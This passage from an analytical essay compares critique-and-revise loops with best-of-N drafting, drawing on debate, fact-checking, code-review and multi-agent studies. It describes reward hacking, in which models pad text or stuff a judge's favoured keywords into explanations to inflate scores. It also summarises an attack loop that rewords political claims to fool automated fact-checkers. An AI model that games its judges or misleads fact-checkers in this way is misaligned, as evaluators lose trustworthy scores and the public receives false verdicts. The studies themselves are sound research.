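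The 0.53 is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real scores may not be normally distributed. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests on computer programs, an automatic scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect scorer's gain. Some language-model judges with a correlation of just 0.12 achieved 74%, because they ordered the top few answers well, which is what matters for choosing a winner, even though their scores tracked quality poorly overall.

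#### When the gain can turn into a loss

In the calculation above, an imperfect judge slows real progress but never reverses it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares that situation to picking basketball players by height alone, and distinguishes it from a worse one in which optimisation pushes past the range where the proxy works. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as an example of the worse case. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may always be better, so a scoring model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after it has stopped helping. Among the clinic's first drafts, a full page probably does beat three lines, but recipients throw away a four-page letter. Independent drafts are rarely that long, but a loop that adds a paragraph every round will eventually reach four pages.

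Length is the best-known feature of this kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learn to pad their text with repeated statements, empty phrases and elaborate formatting when training rewards a high score. A judge may also favour smooth sentences and faultless grammar, or a familiar structure, such as an opening that restates the question followed by neat bullet points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that found keywords a judge favoured and changed a model's instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. Wahi reports that after a change of this sort, the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

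These features can have some value in themselves. On the Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues studied, longer replies changed more people's minds and more model verdicts. Replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's did better with people but worse with models. A judge that scores longer replies higher may therefore be right up to a point, but one that scores replies higher for staying close to the original wording would mislead the writer from the start.

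A judge can also make harmless errors. Wahi points out that if it gives every letter two points too many, the ranking stays the same. Only errors that vary from letter to letter matter, because a loop can select for them.

#### How a critic can make it worse

A critic can ask for features that raise the judge's score, whereas independent drafts contain them only by chance. The risk of inflated scores is greatest when the critic and judge are the same model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model edit college application essays in one role and criticise and score them in another. They suspected that both roles misinterpreted the scoring guide in the same way, so the edits moved towards essays that both overrated. With the older model GPT-3.5, scores did diverge from human ratings, mainly when both roles were given the same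 amount of earlier conversation.

Some critics learn to do this in training. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define the value of a criticism as the probability that a revision based on it beats the original, and train critics to maximise that value. This makes sense if the aim is useful criticism, since it measures a criticism by its results and not by how clever it sounds. But a judge model decides which version is better, so if that model favours bullet points, a criticism that recommends them will get a high value.

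### Why all three can be true at once

The information and selection explanations are about what raises the score, while the judge-pleasing explanation is about whether a higher score means better text. All three can easily apply to a single critique-and-revise loop.

Suppose that a loop's final letter scores a hypothetical 2.5 standard deviations above the average first draft, and that best-of-16 uses the same compute. Selection alone would have produced a gain of 1.77, so most of the rise in score was available without a critic, and criticism added the other 0.73 on balance. If a trial with residents then finds a real gain of 0.6, the judge's scores greatly overstated the gain.

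Beating best-of-N shows that the criticism contained information about how to raise the score. The 0.73 doesn't prove that the critic identified what persuades residents, because the critic might have identified what the judge rewards. Only a different judge or real readers can show whether the criticism also contained information about persuasion.

### What each explanation predicts

Three kinds of test can help tell the explanations apart: comparing results at a matched budget, changing the critic, and testing the text on human readers.

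| Test | Information | Selection | Judge-pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop against best-of-N at a matched budget | The loop wins, most clearly when attempts are few | A tie, or a loss for the loop | The loop may win, but its lead shrinks when an unrelated judge scores the texts |
| Change of critic | A critic that knows more about the task or the reader helps more | No difference, if cost and variety of drafts stay the same | The score rises with the critic's similarity to the judge |
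| Human readers | The loop's lead over best-of-N carries over | The loop's text and the best-of-N text do about equally well | Readers respond much less than the scores suggest, and possibly worse after more rounds |

Even when both methods get the same number of attempts, the result can depend on what that number is. *LILO* (2025), a method that uses feedback in words to find designs that suit a decision-maker, had its largest advantage over methods using scores or preferences after few trials, and the other methods caught up as trials accumulated. We would expect this pattern if criticism works by narrowing the search, since enough blind attempts would eventually search the same space. A comparison at four attempts could therefore favour the loop while one at four hundred shows a tie, and both could be correct. Experimenters can also run the carrot-cake test, which replaces the criticism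 with irrelevant text of the same length and checks whether the score still rises as much.

The effect of changing the critic is harder to interpret, because under the information explanation a stronger critic should help only if the writer can carry out its advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a case in which two critics commented on a martial-arts story. The larger critic's comments were rated higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the small model revising the story followed them far less well (3.50 against 8.75 for adherence). The smaller critic had asked for local changes, such as adding a rival. Cases like this were chosen deliberately, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Still, because the writer may be unable to follow the advice, a stronger critic's failure to help is weak evidence against the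 information explanation.

Replacing the critic with a model from another company does not fully test the judge-pleasing explanation either. The eight models that Chen and colleagues compared agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so the new critic may share the judge's preferences. Replacing the critic with a person who knows the clinic's residents would be a more informative test.

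A trial on human readers needs at least three texts: an ordinary first draft, the winner of best-of-N and the loop's final version. Without the best-of-N winner, researchers could not tell whether a real gain came from criticism or from selection. The trial also needs many readers if the letters differ as little as in the example above. The clinic would have to send each letter to more than 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attendance from 10% to 10.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

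## Criticism compared with the same number of single-model attempts

The most direct comparison of criticism with extra drafts on persuasive text dates from the last weeks of 2023, when Khan and colleagues ran it with models that have long since been overtaken. Their main question was whether a judge that can't check the facts gets closer to the truth by hearing two models argue. To see what happens as arguments become more persuasive, they needed debaters of many strengths, so they gave a few models different amounts of drafting and criticism.

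### Twenty debaters and a judge that has not read the story

Each debate was about a question on a science-fiction story, usually about 7,000 tokens long. The question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Two models that could read the story each defended one answer over three rounds. A judge model, which saw the arguments but not the story, then picked an answer. Both debaters argued both sides of every question, and the one whose answers the judge picked more often counted as more persuasive.

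The 20 debaters were built on four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The simplest debaters wrote a single draft of each argument. Best-of-N debaters wrote several drafts and used the one that a selecting model rated most likely to win. Criticism debaters wrote one draft, received the most useful of 2 or 16 criticisms, and revised the draft once. Two debaters combined the methods, using the best of four drafts, the most useful of eight criticisms and the best of four revisions.

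A full tournament would have taken 190 matches, so Khan and colleagues played 40, pairing debaters of similar strength, with 291 questions in each match. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings give one half, and a lead of 46 points gives 56.6%.

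To compare budgets, the team counted calls to the models that write. A debater that chooses among N drafts and C criticisms makes 2N + C calls per argument (N drafts, C criticisms and N revisions), while best-of-N makes N. With four drafts and eight criticisms, the debater therefore makes 16 of these calls, the same as best-of-16. Each method also makes 16 calls for choosing.

To enforce a length limit, the team generated three candidates for every argument it needed, but this count includes only one of the three. If the criticisms needed no spares, best-of-16 required 48 texts and the combined method 32, so the comparison may slightly favor best-of-N.

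The table gives the win rate of the debater that used criticism. Both debaters in each row run on the same model. GPT-4-Turbo judged the tournament, and the other two judges read the same debates afterwards.

| Writer model | Debater with criticism (calls) | Opponent (calls) | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 criticisms (18) | One draft (1) | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
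| Claude 2.1 | 2 criticisms (4) | One draft (1) | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 criticisms (18) | Best of 4 (4) | 43.4% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 criticisms (18) | Best of 4 (4) | 43.0% | 45.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 4 with 8 criticisms (16) | Best of 8 (8) | 42.7% | 46.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Best of 4 with 8 criticisms (16) | Best of 8 (8) | 49.1% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

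With this many questions, the standard error of a win rate is roughly two percentage points. Criticism helped Claude 2.1 compared with a plain draft. Under the tournament's own judge, the 18 calls used for criticism gave GPT-4-Turbo almost no improvement. Best-of-four beat 16 criticisms with both models and used less than a quarter of the calls. Khan and colleagues conclude that criticism improves on a plain draft, but less than best-of-N does, and they suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

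They also found that the combined method was weaker than best-of-N alone for the same number of model calls. This finding relies on the ratings, because best-of-16 and the combined method never debated each other using the same model. Under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, best-of-16 ranked second of the 20 debaters and the combined method eighth when both used GPT-4-Turbo. When both used Claude 2.1, they ranked fourth and seventh.

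### Why best-of-N may have had an easier task

GPT-4-Turbo selected drafts for the best-of-N debaters and was also the judge, so these debaters could in effect learn in advance which of their drafts the judge preferred. The other two judges had no part in the selection, and criticism did better with them in all six rows of the table. With Claude 2.1 as writer, the combined method beat best-of-8 under both of these judges. It also ranked above best-of-16, which uses the same number of calls as the combined method.

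Some of this shift may only reflect poor judging by GPT-3.5-Turbo, since frequent guessing pulls every result towards 50%, but guessing can't move a result past 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that Claude 2.1's best-of-N versions fell in the rankings because the selecting model no longer matched the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as writer, best-of-N finished ahead under every judge, though only narrowly in one match. Extra drafts therefore gave the stronger writer a consistent advantage, while the weaker writer's advantage depended on selecting drafts with a model that shared the judge's preferences.

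The criticism debaters also divided their calls oddly. The 18-call version used 16 calls to criticise one draft and only one to revise it. The same number of calls could have covered a first draft and eight rounds of criticism and revision, with one left over, but the tournament included no such debater. The results therefore concern revision based on one carefully chosen criticism and provide little evidence about many repeated rounds.

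In early trials, revision often made arguments much longer, and the revised arguments won more often, so the team was unsure whether criticism had improved them or just lengthened them. It ran a small tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, and longer arguments received higher ratings. Criticised arguments tended to be longer even within the main tournament's strict length limit, so the judge's preference for longer arguments should have helped them in the matches they lost.

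### An argument with nobody to answer it

Khan and colleagues also tested a one-sided format. A single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and a judge model could ask it questions. The judge then chose the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 76% after a debate and 48% with no arguments.

As optimisation made debaters more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. With lone advocates, the judge's accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, because those defending wrong answers gained more. The team's explanation is that models trained to be honest already argue well for true answers, so arguments for false ones have more room to improve.

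Best-of-N was more persuasive than criticism in both formats, so the choice of method matters less here than the presence of an opponent. Adversarial text, such as a letter, a reworded claim or a piece of propaganda, usually reaches its target with no opponent arguing against it, so there is little reason to expect the encouraging result from the debates to apply.

### Ten attempts at a fact-checking system

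In a more recent study, Bethany and colleagues used verdicts from the target itself. They had a model reword 500 political statements that the site PolitiFact had rated, to try to make automated fact-checking systems label true claims false or false claims true. The systems returned only a label. To count as a success, a rewrite also had to keep the original meaning and read naturally.

Every variant allowed up to ten attempts per claim. In the simplest, a writer (GPT-4o) reworded the claim with fixed instructions and no feedback from its failures. In the full loop, a second copy of GPT-4o read all the failed attempts so far and revised the writer's instructions after each failure. In a middle variant, the second copy saw only the latest failure. All figures below are attack success rates.

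| Fact-checking system | No feedback | Latest failure only | Full loop | Full loop's rewrites after the plain-language defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ClaimBuster (an older system) | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Repeated attempts with no feedback achieved most of the full loop's success rate on the three modern systems: 66% of it on ICL, 89% on Perplexity and 73% on Verifact. With the same access to these systems, the loop added 10.24 percentage points on ICL, 5.40 on Perplexity and 4.42 on Verifact. Older methods that swap individual words or letters succeeded at most 3.90% of the time on the same systems, but they had to practise on a stand-in model, so much of that gap may be due to their more limited access to the target systems.

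Bethany and colleagues write in their summary that the loop helps most against the most robust targets, but their table doesn't quite support this. Perplexity was the hardest system to mislead, yet the loop's gain was largest on ICL, in both points and relative terms. The loop did add more on the two hardest systems than on the two easiest, which supports a weaker version of the claim. With 500 claims, the gain on Verifact is small enough that it could be chance, and on ClaimBuster the middle variant did slightly worse than no feedback. Each variant was also run only once, so the models' own randomness wasn't measured.

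The study gave each variant the same number of attempts on the target, but the full loop made up to twice as many model calls, and its second model had to process a growing history. The comparison therefore can't show what the no-feedback variant would have achieved with the extra calls.

It is also unclear how the feedback helped. It flagged rewrites that the fact-checker labelled correctly and rewrites that had changed the meaning or read badly. Part of the gain may come from wasting fewer attempts on invalid rewrites, and the published rates don't separate this from getting better at misleading the fact-checker. The no-feedback variant doesn't review its attempts, so it is not a test of "a single LLM with self-reflection", although the paper treats it as one.

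#### The defence

As a defence, another model restated each claim in plain language before it reached the fact-checker. This reduced attack success rates on the three modern systems by 65%, 49% and 48%, a large effect for one extra model call. The older system remained easy to mislead.

These figures measure the defence against an attack that was not adapted to it. Bethany and colleagues simplified rewrites that the loop had produced against undefended systems. They do not report running the loop again with the defence in place, where each failed attempt would have provided information about the defended system. A fresh attack could succeed more often, but the study offers no way to estimate by how much. A rerun would also have tested the loop, because feedback ought to help against an unfamiliar defence.

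### Seven times the cost

The evidence for criticism is harder to interpret for technical documents, because their quality is more open to dispute than a fact-checker's label or a wrong answer to a reading question. Zhou and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, write documents for five tasks, five times each, with three amounts of review. Model scorers marked the results out of 50. The average score was 23.8 without review, 24.7 with one reviewer and one round, and 26.2 with two reviewers, two rounds and a procedure for settling disputes. This last setup cost seven times as much as producing the document without review.

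The main scorer, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had also written the documents, and its training may have given it the same preferences in both roles. A second scorer found a rise of only 2.7%, from 29.4 to 30.2, which was not statistically significant. That model was not independent either, because it had also been one of the two reviewers. Zhou and colleagues put the true improvement somewhere between 2.7% and the main scorer's 10.1%, but it could be smaller than 2.7% if both scorers favour revised documents.

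The average also combines very different results across tasks. Scores rose by 27.6% for security audits, 20.8% for code and 15.6% for system designs. They barely changed when the task was itself a review, and they fell by 7.5% for requirements analysis, where review removed necessary content. Telling one reviewer to look for omissions reduced that loss but did not eliminate it. When disputes went to a third model, it upheld the writer's refusal 58% of the time and sided fully with the reviewer only 15% of the time, which suggests that many of the criticisms were not worth following.

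The study did not test a single model with the same budget. Zhou and colleagues argue that spending alone doesn't explain the gain, and cite a cost per point of quality of $0.0045 with full review and $0.0007 without. Those figures show that each point became more than six times as expensive, but not what seven plain drafts would have scored. By the best-of-N arithmetic, the best of seven drafts should score about 1.35 standard deviations above the average one. If repeated drafts of the same document vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points out of 50, choosing the best of seven would match the whole 2.4-point gain.

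### Is it the criticism, or just another pass?

Two studies from 2026 removed the criticism and kept the revision.

*Refining Over Resampling* makes this comparison for mathematics. Its method generates eight solutions to a problem, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and takes a majority vote over the results. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 58.0%, almost double the 29.4% from a majority vote over eight unrefined solutions.

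Both methods started with the same number of solutions, but refinement used far more computation. Generating eight solutions takes 8 calls, and refining them takes another 96, for a total of 104. The researchers acknowledge that this is not an equal-compute comparison, and they report accuracy gained per unit of extra computation instead. That measure can show that refinement improves accuracy, but testing whether refinement is the better use of the extra computation would require a vote over many more plain solutions.

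A more informative test removes the criticism. When the model rewrote and corrected its solutions without criticism, its accuracy was still 55.6%, which preserved 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained over plain voting. Adding criticism raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 80.4% to 81.6%. The effect was larger on some smaller sets of problems, but there a gain of 6.67 points can mean two problems out of thirty. The test also slightly favoured criticism, since the version without it made about 72 calls and the version with it made 104.

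One finding in the same paper counts against simply drawing more drafts. When the researchers grouped solutions to a set of competition problems by approach, two solutions contained about 1.2 distinct approaches on average, and 32 contained only about 2.5, so most of the extra solutions repeated earlier approaches. If a model's letters are equally alike, best-of-32 may offer only a few distinct approaches to choose from.

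Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found more in favour of criticism. They separated the model that writes the first draft from the one that revises it, and varied the size of each and of the critic. They also ran every combination with no critic, so that the reviser worked from the draft alone. Adding the smallest critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, raised average results on all five tasks:

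| Task | Average gain from the smallest critic, on the task's own scale |
|---|---|
| Improving the speed of computer programs | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Planning meetings | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Summarising news | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Writing a missing sentence in a story | 3.7 to 4.0 |

This comparison comes close to a matched budget, although the paper doesn't present it as one. At least one of the other two models in each combination had 32 billion parameters, so a critic with 0.6 billion adds about 2% to the computation for texts of similar length, plus the computation needed to read its comments. Both versions had an extra pass, so that can't explain the gain, and the small amount of extra computation is unlikely to explain it.

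Yang and colleagues did not compare the loop with best-of-N, and their models always produced their most probable output, so repeated drafts would have been identical. Their result also seems to conflict with the work of Bai and colleagues and the translation study by Liu and colleagues, where leaving out criticism did not clearly worsen the results. The difference in tasks may explain this. A meeting plan that breaks a rule is wrong, and a critic that notices the error saves the reviser from searching for it, while a decent translation gives a critic less to find.

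The reviser's size mattered a great deal, while the critic's mattered little. With the largest models in the roles other than reviser, 12 of 30 combinations ended with a text worse than the first draft. Yang and colleagues examined 50 of the worst failures, in which the smallest model did the revising. In 41 of them, the reviser had damaged parts of the text that were already right, even though the criticism was not misleading.

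### Several agents against one

Work on larger systems, usually called multi-agent workflows, raises the same question of whether several models do better than one with the same resources. The models in these systems may divide a task, debate it or vote on it, as well as criticize each other's output.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six well-known workflows with a single agent on ten sets of problems, using GPT-4.1 throughout. The single agent solved 76.65% of 3,302 problems. One workflow, which repeatedly revises its agents' instructions, solved 79.70% using 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 percentage points lower than the single agent.

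The agents had the same limits on their steps, but the workflows could call them any number of times, so some workflows used more tokens than the single agent and others used fewer. Three of the five losing workflows used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, which partly accounts for their lower scores. The same explanation does not apply to the other two. ChatEval, in which agents discuss one another's answers, used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored lower overall.

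ChatEval was far ahead on one of the ten sets, scoring 85.33% against 63.08% on following precise writing instructions. Of the ten, this task is the closest to revising a letter from a list of faults. When first attempts are usually right, further discussion has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Fu and colleagues followed 371 school mathematics problems from ChatEval's first answer to its last, and found that discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and made 36 right ones wrong.

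Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, gave the single agent the same compute budget as the workflow and access to the same kinds of tools. Before any special training, the workflows raised the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 20.70% to 32.09%, and that of a model with 9 billion from 30.75% to 47.50%.

The tasks help explain the margin. Guo and colleagues wanted work that one agent could not already handle, so they made existing problems harder, partly by bundling several questions into one task. They note that on the usual problems, re-evaluations often find little or no gain over a strong single agent. Their workflows could also assign different parts of a task to different agents. A one-page letter has few parts to assign, so the results are good evidence for dividing up large jobs but weak evidence for criticising short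 texts.

### How far this carries over to persuasion

Most of these tasks have an answer that can be checked. A mathematical solution is right or wrong, a program passes or fails its tests, a meeting plan obeys or breaks the rules, and a fact-checker returns a label. Zhou and colleagues' documents and the sentence in the story have no such answer, so a model's opinion has to be used instead. The debates fall in between because the question has a right answer, but the debater aims to persuade the judge regardless of what that answer is.

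Single-model prompting looks strong on checkable tasks because correct solutions agree with one another and wrong ones usually differ, so a simple vote picks out the right answer without a judge. Forty good letters to residents may have nothing in common, so somebody has to choose among them, and the advantage of extra drafts depends on how well they choose. Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debaters had the best possible chooser for their purpose, but their lead still shrank when the judge changed.

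Criticism is also weaker when nobody can check the result. A critic can point to a broken rule in a logic puzzle, but it has to guess what residents will object to in a letter. Yang and colleagues reported the smallest gains on summaries and the story, where faults are hardest to define, though the five scales are not strictly comparable.

The fact-checking study's findings carry over well to other attacks on classifiers but provide little evidence about people. The debates are still the most relevant evidence here on persuasion itself, and their results support extra drafts over criticism. But the models were old, the debaters that used criticism revised each argument only once, and the judge was a program.

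### When criticism earns its cost

Criticism seems worthwhile when attempts on the target are scarce and model calls are cheap. A red team that can send only ten texts to a system has good reason to think carefully between attempts, and the full loop beat ten blind attempts on all four fact-checkers, although two of the gains were small. Criticism also makes sense when drafts resemble one another, or when nearly all of them share an identifiable fault, such as a missing address. If the critic is much smaller than the writer, it adds so little compute that even a modest gain justifies using it.

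Extra drafts are the better choice when they differ substantially and a reliable judge can choose among them. They are also less risky, because a bad draft in a set of sixteen does no harm if the judge rejects it, whereas a bad revision can ruin a text that was fine, especially if the writer is weak. With a small budget, it therefore makes sense to generate a few independent drafts first, then criticise the best one if it still has an obvious fault. The combined debaters worked in roughly this way, and they at least did better than those that used their whole budget to criticise a single draft.

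None of these studies pits a loop of many rounds against best-of-N on one-sided persuasive text with a fully matched budget. The experiment would not be hard to run. Take 800 short writing tasks as harmless as the clinic's letter, allow 16 calls for each, and compare four ways of spending them:

- independent drafts
- a few drafts, then rounds of revision without criticism
- a few drafts, then rounds of criticism and revision
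- the same rounds, but with each criticism taken from a different task

The last is there to test whether the content of the criticism matters.

All four methods should use the same model to choose among versions, with its calls counted in the budget, and a different model should give the final verdict. A shared length limit would prevent any method from winning by padding its text. With 800 tasks, the experimenters would have about an 80% chance of detecting that one method wins 55% of its comparisons with another, a slightly smaller lead than best-of-four held over criticism in the debates. The writing would take at most 51,200 calls. Repeating the experiment with budgets of 4 and 64 calls would show whether criticism helps mainly when the budget is small. A smaller trial with human readers could then compare the two best methods.

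## Whether the critic must be a different model

A builder who decides to pay for criticism still has to choose a critic. The usual advice is to bring in a second model, but that can mean four different things:

- different weights: another model does the criticising, perhaps one from another company (weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it knows)
- a fresh session: the same model criticises the draft in a new conversation, without the exchange in which it wrote the draft
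- a different role: the same model gets instructions to criticise instead of write
- different information: the critic sees something that the writer didn't, such as a test result, or lacks something that the writer had, such as the clinic's instructions

Most studies change several factors at once. Zhou and colleagues' full review, for example, added reviewers, roles and rounds together, so nobody can tell which of them raised the scores.

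### Errors a model overlooks in its own text

The best-known evidence against self-criticism comes from older models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that these models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. That could be a reason to use a different model, but it could equally be a reason to give the same model better information or show it the draft in a different way.

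Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed only how the model saw the error. Each of 14 models received the same wrong answer either in the user's message or as the start of its own reply, which it then continued. The blind spot is the share of its success that a model loses when the error appears to be its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with its own error) / (success rate with the user's error)

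A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models could have corrected many of their own errors but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui planted those errors, however. When models were given errors they had made themselves, presented as the user's text, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the presentation therefore fixes some errors, but most need something more. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models train on text full of corrections, so their blind spot is probably smaller.

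The obvious way to make a model's draft look like someone else's is to have the model review it in a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, scripts and programs and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Its score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct, was 28.6% in a fresh session, 27.1% for one review in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review there. Only the fresh session's lead over the second review was statistically significant. Song first reported a larger advantage but withdrew that claim after failing to verify the records of one run.

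In another condition, the fresh session also received the writer's instructions, and the score fell to 23.8%. This fits the idea that a critic notices more if it doesn't know those instructions, but the difference could be due to chance. Song measured only which errors the model found, not whether revision improved the text.

### Whether models favour their own text

A model that overrates its own writing will find few faults in it as a critic and score it too highly as a judge. But a model may also rate its own text highly because the text is good.

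Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients from a list of 200, thirty times, then scored all the models' selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The advantage shrank to 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

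Labels had a much larger effect. The judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when the label named another language model, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction. It is therefore better to hide the author's identity, which only requires a fresh session.

Unlike these selections, real letters have a style that a model might recognise. Even so, the evidence from written text is less alarming than the usual warnings. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured feedback from their own model family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third marked its own family down by 2.8. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how much a judge favours its own wrong answers with how much it favours another model's equally wrong ones. According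 to Chae and colleagues, that study attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality at all.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a liking for model-written text, with no detectable premium for a judge's own.

### Changing the reviewer but not the draft

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested reviewers with different weights fairly by giving them all the same drafts, which were solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, giving reasons, and the writer revised the rejected ones once. With the same model as reviewer, the total rose to 58, which could be chance. With gpt-oss-20b, from a different model family, it rose to 64 and no right answer was lost. With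 Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems, no final answer changed.

The gap between 58 and 64 could also be chance, but the two reviewers clearly differed in what they rejected. The writer's own model rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, which is the opposite of self-preference, while gpt-oss-20b rejected one. The 18 rejections did little harm because the writer changed only three of those answers, each from right to wrong. A writer that accepted more of the rejections would probably have lost more right answers.

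The version with an outside reviewer used 3,511 tokens per problem, compared with 668 for an unreviewed answer. Taking a vote among five independent answers would use about as many tokens, but Tanveer did not test this.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. The reviewer read the writer's program alongside the original problem, had no way to test it, and returned a final version. It therefore both critiqued and revised the draft, and no written criticism passed between the models.

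| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.389 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.382 |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.312 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.443 |

Claude's review raised Codex's success rate by 18.1 points, but Codex's review of its own work raised it by 12.9. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, Claude's results got worse. Xiang and colleagues point out that Claude was also the stronger programmer, so their design can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one. Two equally strong models would make a cleaner test.

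The instructions may have made the harm worse by requiring the reviewer to return a program every time, which encouraged it to rewrite drafts that already worked. Not every fix involved better reasoning, either. One only removed formatting that had kept the test software from reading the program. Anyone with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the programs alone, because it solved more problems than any reviewed version of Codex's drafts, at about half the price of the best reviewed version.

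A weaker critic can still be useful. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model's criticism raised a stronger model's score from 71.67 to 75.00, and Yang and colleagues found a small critic nearly as useful as a large one. In both cases the critic only gave advice, whereas in the code experiment the weaker model rewrote the program itself, so the stronger model could not ignore a bad suggestion.

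A critic from a different developer is more likely to have different blind spots than another model from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes when they come from the same developer or share a base design. It also found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Using a different model as the critic may therefore help less as models improve.

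### One model in every role

If the critic has the writer's weights, it may not need to be a separate agent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared workflows built from several copies of one model with a single copy that played all the roles in turn, in one conversation. The study made twelve comparisons on code, mathematics and reading questions, using the older model GPT-4o mini and two workflow designs. The single copy scored within two points of the full workflow in eleven of them and 3.7 points lower in the other. Its estimated cost was usually lower, because a single conversation doesn't have to process the shared text again for each agent.

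The paper also proves that if every role calls the same model with the same instructions, visible text and random choices, one copy produces the same results as several. This is close to a truism, but the experiment went further by letting the single copy see the whole conversation, including text that separate agents might not have seen. This seldom hurt the results.

This result doesn't apply to workflows that mix models, because the proof assumes that every role uses the same weights. Instructions can make a model act as a critic, but they can't give it knowledge that only the other model has. The researchers tested one mixed workflow, which combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It roughly matched the best single-model workflow on three of six problem sets and fell behind on the other three. A program designed that workflow, and the researchers say that a better design might benefit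 from mixing models.

Whether the critic and reviser share a conversation may matter more in adversarial work. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) argues that diagnosis and rewriting in red-teaming belong in separate sessions, because the context that helps a model explain a failure can also make the harmful purpose of the next attempt more obvious to it.

### Training a critic to give useful advice

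A builder can train a copy of the writer's own model as the critic instead of using a different model. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *RefCritic*, with two 14-billion-parameter writers, an ordinary model and a reasoning model. The table gives the writers' accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Method | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
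| One answer | 14.4% | 49.1% |
| Self-criticism, then revision | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| Trained critic, then revision | 21.2% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 19.2% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote over 64 answers | 23.3% | 62.0% |
| The same 64, but the trained critic first removes answers it judges wrong | 24.4% | 68.1% |

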